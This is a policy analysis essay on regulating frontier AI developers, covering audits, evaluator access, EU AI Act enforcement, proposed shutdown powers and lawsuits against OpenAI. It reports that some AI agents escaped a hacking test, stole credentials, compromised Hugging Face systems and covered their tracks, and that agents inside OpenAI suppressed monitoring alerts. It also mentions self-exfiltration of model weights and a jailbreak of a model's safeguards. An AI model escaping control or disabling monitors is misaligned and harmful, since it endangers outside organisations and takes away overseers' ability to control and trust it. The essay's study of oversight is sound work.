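Auditors could examine a model's internal workings, its training process, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions. They could also interview staff, and they would have more access at the higher levels. AAL-1 already matches the best current practice, so under the proposal most developers would catch up with the leaders, and the leaders would go one step further. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though this doesn't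 make their description of current practice less useful.

The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. It looks at the company's controls as well as its models, as an AAL-2 audit would. But the Act gives auditors a right to materials and doesn't mention interviewing employees or testing models. An auditor who reads only documents may not notice that one is missing, or that engineers ignore the written procedures. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare companies with industry best practice, which the Act doesn't require.

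The annual audit schedule is another weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Under SB 315, a developer could finish its annual audit in January, release a much more capable model in February and not be audited again until the next year.

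### What outside researchers can see and publish

Researchers who examine companies by agreement often see more than the Illinois Act guarantees, but they have to negotiate for that access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

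Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. It will look for signs that training rewarded models for covertly working against the company, and assess whether OpenAI would notice if models did this. OpenAI will provide selected models, saved versions from different stages of training, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. This selection could limit the investigation, because the team may not know in advance which models or records it needs to find hidden misbehaviour.

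Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees, such as an engineer's remark that a monitoring system often fails, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

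This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Employees may be reluctant to talk even without the rule. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News.

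Evaluators who test a model just before release have much less time. SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days but received four, so it reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed these limits because the standard calls for evaluators to report the conditions they worked under. The disclosure lets readers discount the result, but it didn't get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies will keep dictating such terms until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

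Government testers don't need a developer's business, but they can face political pressure. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the small US centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The British institute also relies on companies' cooperation, because it is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model. With more money, a government can hire better testers, but money alone doesn't get them access to models or let them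 publish.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies have reasons to limit what outsiders see. Each additional person with access to a model creates another opportunity for theft, and a stolen model could end up with criminals or a hostile government. Evaluators are also scarce, so the same firm may examine competing developers, which creates a commercial risk. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could learn things at one that would be valuable to the other, even without copying any files.

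But these risks apply mainly to certain kinds of access. An auditor can check whether a company completed a promised test by reading the test records, without handling the model's weights. If an audit requires more sensitive material, a few auditors can examine it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. The Illinois Act allows the same kind of precautions, so security is a weak argument against its audit.

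The stronger concern is that a company could use these precautions to hide bad news. METR can publicly object to Anthropic's redactions, but the Illinois Act gives auditors no such right, and a developer could forbid such objections in the confidentiality agreement. Illinois could reduce this danger by letting the attorney general's staff read the full report on the developer's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditor. They could then check whether each redaction was necessary without taking away a copy that someone might steal.

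## The EU AI Act and the power to stop a model

California and Illinois rely mainly on fines of $1 million to $3 million per violation to make developers follow their safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines and also lets officials take a model off the market. The Act itself sets developers' duties, so a company can't escape them by rewriting its own promises. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

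### What developers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists them:

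- Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- Document serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

Developers who publish a model under an open licence still have these duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disasters. They also include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which go beyond the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53.

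Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed.

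*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the research organisation Institute for Law and AI, explains the benefits of signing the Code. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and plans to concentrate on whether they follow the Code. Signatories also know more precisely what officials expect. For example, the Code asks for test results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning that testers must try to bring out everything it can do. A developer that reported only a weak test would not meet that standard, whereas under SB 53 it could have promised only a weak test.

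The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had several ways to act, from mild to severe:

1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, under Article 91.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, under Article 92.
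3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk.
4. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before release. LawAI is more cautious, because the Act is mainly about models on the EU market and how far it covers development is less certain.

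For the developer in the earlier example, with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. That is three times the cost of the $200 million precaution. If the company feared nothing but the fine, it would take the precaution only if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of being caught and fined the full amount. Liability lowers the chance needed, because the precaution then also saves the company some expected damages:

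| What the company faces besides the fine | Net cost of the precaution | Chance of the maximum fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | 33% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | $150 million | 25% |
| Strict liability, always enforced | $100 million | 17% |
| No liability, and $1 billion in lost sales from the delay | $1,200 million | Even a certain fine is too small |

The last row shows why the power to restrict a model matters. If European customers supplied a quarter of the developer's revenue, losing them for six months would cost it $2.5 billion. The fine would bring the total to $3.1 billion, and a 39% chance of losing that much would be enough to justify both the precaution and the delay.

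These figures assume the maximum fine. If the company expected half of that, the 33% in the first row would become 67%. But the Commission has imposed large fines under other laws. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) mentions penalties totalling €890 million against Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms.

### The first steps

The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may well have seen them.

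Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. But Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, and that some of the companies are Chinese. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more reliable on who received which request.

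OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links these requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed this in October. The subjects she described match those of the first August set, so these were probably the same letters.

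Meanwhile, the Commission has been preparing to check the answers. It is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser. A panel of 60 experts advises it, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A spokesman said in September that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control.

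A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and by early December it appeared not to have announced an Article 92 evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these rules. But a company has to answer carefully, because the Commission can fine it for giving misleading information. The requests are also limited because officials can only ask about incidents they have heard of.

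### Which incidents a company must report

Article 55(1)(c) is meant to solve that problem by making developers report "serious incidents" without undue delay. LawAI traces the difficulty to the Act's history. Lawmakers first wrote rules for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, and added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared. They kept the old definition of a serious incident, which covers four kinds of harm:

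- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On a literal reading of the rules, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody was hurt, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

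The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model, not only attacks on one, because a model that copies itself out is already the attacker and because the Code requires a report whenever a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious breach. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose of telling officials about risks that only companies can see, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

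Companies and officials could also disagree about how the Act applies to unreleased models. An internal OpenAI model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent.

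LawAI compares three incidents from 2026:

| Incident | What happened | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Agents flooded a registry for Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No |
| Australian government health portal, June | A breach of the portal | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Hugging Face, July | Agents escaped a test and compromised part of the company's systems | Yes |

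LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. Hugging Face's disclosure may also have contributed, because it left OpenAI with little to gain by not reporting the attack to the AI Office. Three incidents at one company are too few to establish the cause, but the report on the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that the duty would get a company to report a secret incident.

LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that the reporting duty covers attacks by models, and near misses that reveal a materially higher risk. It also wants the duty to cover internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, though it isn't sure the Act allows this. It also suggests rewarding companies for reporting, as aviation does by shielding people from sanctions when they report incidents. The Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A full shield might let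 a careless developer avoid a $600 million fine by reporting its own wrongdoing, so it seems safer to promise only that companies that report openly will be treated as acting in good faith.

Better reporting in Europe could also help American states, because the Act lets EU regulators share some of what they learn with their US counterparts.

### What California's expert panel proposed

On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. State agencies prepared them with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. The recommendations would move California from enforcing companies' own promises towards a system more like Europe's.

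According to the governor's announcement, carried by Random Length News, California would set baseline safety standards, and outside bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that these bodies would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials in Illinois have no right to unredacted findings. California would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers, which would reduce the conflict of interest in paid audits.

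Developers would pay a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one, so the state would need firm rules on how much testing an audit must include.

The shutdown power would apply when a developer can't or won't contain a dangerous system. It would work as follows:

1. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control.
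2. They choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger.
3. The order takes effect immediately, but the developer can challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction.
4. Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down, because a shutdown order is useless if the developer can't carry it out.

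The panel would also let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI. If a model could build its own successor without human input, people might no longer understand or control the process. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and officials could cap the practice. A company is unlikely to accept such a cap alone, because faster research is one of the main advantages it could gain over its rivals. California would also be at a disadvantage if it acted alone and developers could move the work elsewhere. The cap would need a clear definition that separates an engineer asking a model to fix some code from a model planning its own replacement.

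Incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. LawAI's separate recommendations for California would go further by requiring developers to report the theft of unreleased weights or an autonomous cyberattack even if no one is hurt. They would cover every general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, because it isn't publicly known whether the main model behind the Hugging Face attack exceeded SB 53's computing threshold. As algorithms improve, more such models will probably fall below the threshold. LawAI would also let officials compel testimony, since a developer can currently limit what the state learns about internal risks by assessing them less thoroughly.

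None of these proposals is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, speaking to Jefferson Public Radio, promised "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had drafted legislation by 23 November and wanted it passed before he left office.

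### Britain's missing powers

The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached similar conclusions on the same day. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of any legal power to access models or halt their deployment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already complained in September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that British regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block them.

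The business committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping the two bodies separate has a practical advantage, because researchers inside companies might tell the institute less if it could also punish their employers.

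The government has so far focused more on diplomacy. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI that serves the public good. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

Even a country with a strong regulator would need diplomacy. Companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models. Britain can block a service for British customers but can't easily stop a training run in Texas, and the EU faces much the same limit. Recalling an open-weight model also does little, because anyone can download and copy it, so a regulator would have to act before its release.

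### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model without any of these procedures. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, relying on unnamed sources, describes what happened:

1. Amazon learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
2. It took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about the related Mythos model because large US banks planned to use it.
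3. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos.
4. It imposed strict export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.
5. Anthropic took both models offline entirely.

Amazon therefore started the process and the government forced a decision, but Anthropic carried out the full shutdown. Axios doesn't explain why export controls led to American customers losing access too. One possible reason is that Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from domestic ones at such short notice.

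The authority was export control, but Axios doesn't identify the legal provision. It also doesn't give the length of the suspension or Anthropic's losses, so the cost is unclear. A complete stop would cost the invented developer about $55 million a day in revenue. Anthropic's loss would depend on how many customers switched to its other models or came back later.

A jailbreak that gives criminals a powerful hacking tool could justify acting within hours, so the government may have been right. But outsiders can't judge the decision, because no published rule set out what evidence was needed or who should weigh it. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc". He added that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", which suggests that stopping one company's model may achieve little if a rival's has the same weakness.

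Anthropic had not opposed such a power in principle. Earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. In Axios's account, a warning from another company took the place of an outside assessment.

### Stopping too early or too late

Officials should need more evidence to order a longer stop. Suppose a model might cause a $50 billion disaster, and lost revenue fairly measures the cost of a stop. Stopping the hypothetical developer's model for one week would cost about $380 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A three-month stop would cost about $5 billion and would have to lower the chance by 10 points.

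Revenue is only a rough measure of the harm to society from stopping a model. Rivals pick up some of the lost sales, which reduces the harm, but a hospital or bank that suddenly loses its software may be harmed by more than the price it paid. Still, the example supports California's plan to let officials act at once and have a court review the order soon afterwards. It also suggests that officials should need stronger evidence the longer an order lasts, which would go beyond the panel's rule that they lift an order when the danger passes.

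The EU's system gives companies more time to answer, which reduces the risk of error. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be over long before officials had reviewed a company's replies. The power to recall a product is also poorly suited to that case, since most of the damage came from a model that was never on sale. California's proposal is better suited to such an attack because it would cover development as well as deployment.

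Political misuse is harder to prevent. Officials could threaten a company they dislike, or a competitor could exaggerate a danger to get a rival's model suspended. Help Net Security notes that enforcement could worsen relations between the Commission and American AI companies while the EU is pushing for technological independence. A European order against an American model might look like trade policy even if the danger were real. Written criteria, a technical body separate from ministers and a quick appeal would make abuse easier to detect. None of these safeguards were publicly visible in the US government's action against Fable.

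A shutdown power also changes what companies tell the government. If reporting an incident raised the chance of a one-week stop by 10 percentage points, it would cost the hypothetical developer an expected $38 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so the company would do better financially by staying silent. A $600 million fine would outweigh the expected loss from reporting if the chance of being caught and fined exceeded about 6%. If California introduced a shutdown power, it would therefore need either much larger penalties for hiding incidents or a credible promise of leniency for companies that report them.

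The power to stop a model encourages companies to be careful only if careful companies are less likely to have their models stopped. That requires officials to understand the models before an emergency. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that checks just before release tend to be rushed because companies are eager to launch. She proposes assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they are for sale. Officials who had seen a model's last assessment would be much better able to judge an urgent warning from a competitor.

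## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and liability for harm

California's attorney general can ask a judge to make a developer test more safely, but no official in the state can yet order a developer to stop a dangerous test. Attorney General Rob Bonta made such a request on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He relies on laws much older than AI, and no court has yet decided how they apply to a developer whose models escape.

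### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it hadn't released. Developers often remove safeguards for such tests, because refusals would keep them from measuring how well a model can hack. Safety then depends on the test environment, which failed in this case.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that about 700 agents took part. They stole credentials, reached part of Hugging Face's live systems and tried to cover their tracks, apparently to complete the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

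The known damage was modest. Nobody was hurt, and the agents reached five customer datasets. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused some of its training.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness, broke its own internal policies, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight.

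These are allegations, but according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The Hugging Face incident was allegedly one of at least 80. The complaint, which is worded more narrowly than Bonta's public statements, alleges that OpenAI admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count might include an agent that reached the internet and did nothing harmful. Other alleged incidents are clearly more serious. The complaint alleges that some agents got into foreign government databases containing health information and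 that others gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta opened his investigation in September. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their own systems. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according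 to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

On 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. By early December, no ruling or formal answer from OpenAI appeared to be public.

### What the state has to prove

Bonta makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Each of the three words offers a separate route:

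- Fraudulent: the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to show that anyone lost money by believing them.
- Unlawful: the state must show that OpenAI broke some other law, such as a ban on unauthorised access to computers.
- Unfair: the state must show, roughly, that the practice did more harm than good.

Fraud is probably the easiest claim to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's public promises with its records. But it is also the claim least related to safety. A company that had promised nothing could have run the same tests without deceiving anyone, so the fraud claim gives developers the same reason SB 53 does to keep their promises vague.

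The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that governments have used against those who pollute rivers or block roads. The state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and that the interference affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to everyone who relies on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

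OpenAI can reply that its agents broke into a handful of organisations, and that a risk to everyone else isn't yet an interference with anything. It can also argue that it has fixed the problem, so the court has nothing left to stop. The state can answer that second argument by citing OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

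Public nuisance claims have a mixed record outside their traditional uses. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the marketing of a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. Bonta's claim is also closer to a traditional one, such as a suit over factory smoke, because he objects to something OpenAI did on its own computers.

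### What the state wants from the court

California asks for civil penalties, the return of money or profits gained through unfair practices, and court orders that would change how OpenAI operates. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. NPR also mentions damages, but neither the complaint's title nor IBTimes UK's list of remedies includes them.

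The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both named defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. OpenAI could face a far larger penalty for misleading statements about its tests than for the tests themselves. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

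The orders are likely to matter most for safety. They would also require a judge, who probably knows less about AI testing than an agency would, to decide what counts as a secure test environment. And they would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could gain from any delay unless they feared a similar lawsuit.

### Three reasons to take care

California's claims are unusual, since most people who sue over an accident rely on negligence or strict liability. Florida pleaded all three kinds of liability when it sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

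Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts decide whether a developer was negligent by looking at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out would help its defence somewhat, because it suggests that other labs had the same weakness. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony from METR that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But common practice isn't a complete defence, since a court can find a whole industry careless. Each public incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, so a developer that ran the same test in the same way today would have a much weaker case.

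Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm it causes regardless of how careful it was. A hypothetical test worth $1 million to its developer shows the difference. Without proper isolation, the test would cause expected harm of $2 million to outsiders. Isolation costs $500,000 and reduces that expected harm to $600,000.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the test to the developer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
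| Cost of isolation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damages | $0 | $600,000 |
| Developer's gain from running the test | $500,000 | –$100,000 |

Both rules make the developer pay for isolation. Under negligence it then runs the test, even though the test costs more in total than it is worth, while under strict liability it gives up the test. If the test also taught the public something worth $300,000 about the dangers of AI agents, it would be worth running, but the developer would still give it up under strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this as a general objection, because developers capture only part of the benefit of their work. The objection applies especially to safety tests, since a developer that stopped testing for hacking ability would know less about the model it was about to sell.

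Harm caused by escaped test agents is a better candidate for strict liability than most AI harms. Courts usually refuse to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object that has left the maker's control, but these agents were running on OpenAI's own systems. However, courts also consider whether reasonable care could make the activity safe, so Bonta's argument that proper safeguards would have prevented the attack would count against treating such tests as abnormally dangerous.

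Public nuisance works more like regulation of a single company. A court can order better isolation before anyone has suffered a large loss, and no injured person has to come forward. A developer that expects such an order has reason to fix obvious problems beforehand. But it has less guidance than under a regulation, because it can't know in advance which risks a judge will find unreasonable.

### The victim who doesn't sue

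Causation is often the hardest part of a lawsuit over AI, but it is unusually simple here because OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran the agents, and has admitted that the agents carried out the attack. A California law in force since January also bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

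Hugging Face has not joined either lawsuit over the attack. The two companies worked together on the response, and a business that hosts AI models has good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with a leading developer. The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued on 29 September for a court order against further intrusions. LASST says the attack harmed it by forcing it to spend time educating regulators and the public. It argues that OpenAI is unfairly "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

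Whether OpenAI acted knowingly is a harder legal question for LASST than whose agents did it. The computer crime law LASST invokes applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agents were doing. The ban on blaming the AI doesn't clearly settle this, because a company can say it lacked knowledge without saying the AI was responsible.

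Damages lose much of their effect when victims don't know about an incident or don't want to sue. Suppose a developer expects 80 escapes that cost outsiders an average of $500,000 each, for a total of $40 million. A $25 million precaution that prevented them all would be worth buying. But if only 27 of the escapes led to a successful claim, the developer would save just $13.5 million in damages and would decline it. Courts could restore the incentive by making developers pay about three times the harm in successful cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators clarify when courts can award damages above the actual loss, particularly for reckless conduct.

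### Misuse, size and delay

A developer's link to harm is weaker when a user causes it. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned about misuse so often that they will struggle to argue they couldn't foresee it. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and American states could split in the same way over AI, which would make it hard for developers to decide how much care to take.

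Damages also do little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company. A court order against unsafe testing avoids that problem if it comes in time. Florida is instead asking the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. No individual could pay for a catastrophe either, but the threat of losing his own fortune could make a chief executive more careful about putting the company at risk.

Court orders often come too late. In 2000, Californian officials began a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint. An appeals court upheld much of their victory in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Lead paint stays on walls for decades, so the money was still useful. But a ruling on how OpenAI should have contained its 2026 models would be of only historical interest if it took 19 years. Most cases settle sooner, which limits the delay but also means that judges rarely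 rule on what reasonable care requires.

Settlements can still change a company's conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that a settlement with Meta in August encouraged eight states to sue OpenAI in October. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the prospect of a long, expensive lawsuit can itself make companies careful.

### Lawsuits as a stopgap

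Despite these weaknesses, van der Merwe and colleagues see a useful role for tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, until the United States has better regulation. Tort law already applies to every developer without a new statute. Courts can also judge each case on its facts after the harm, rather than having to predict what will go wrong as a regulator does. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since it fell outside SB 53's definition of a safety incident but Bonta could still sue.

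They also think that courts across many states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency. California sued OpenAI despite having a good financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But an elected attorney general may prefer cases with famous defendants and dramatic incidents to duller ones that would prevent more harm.

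A more practical objection is that judges and juries may not understand the evidence. They can rely on expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues concede that many leading experts have close ties to the companies. Evaluators who depend on labs for access might be reluctant to testify against one.

It is also uncertain whether the threat of a lawsuit made OpenAI more careful. Negligence law applied to the company throughout the weeks before the attack. The law may have prevented worse accidents, but the company still didn't monitor its agents as its own researchers wanted.

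### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems, by naming it as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by then. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

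The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving anything about a complicated machine:

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided they are likely. The company can try to disprove them.

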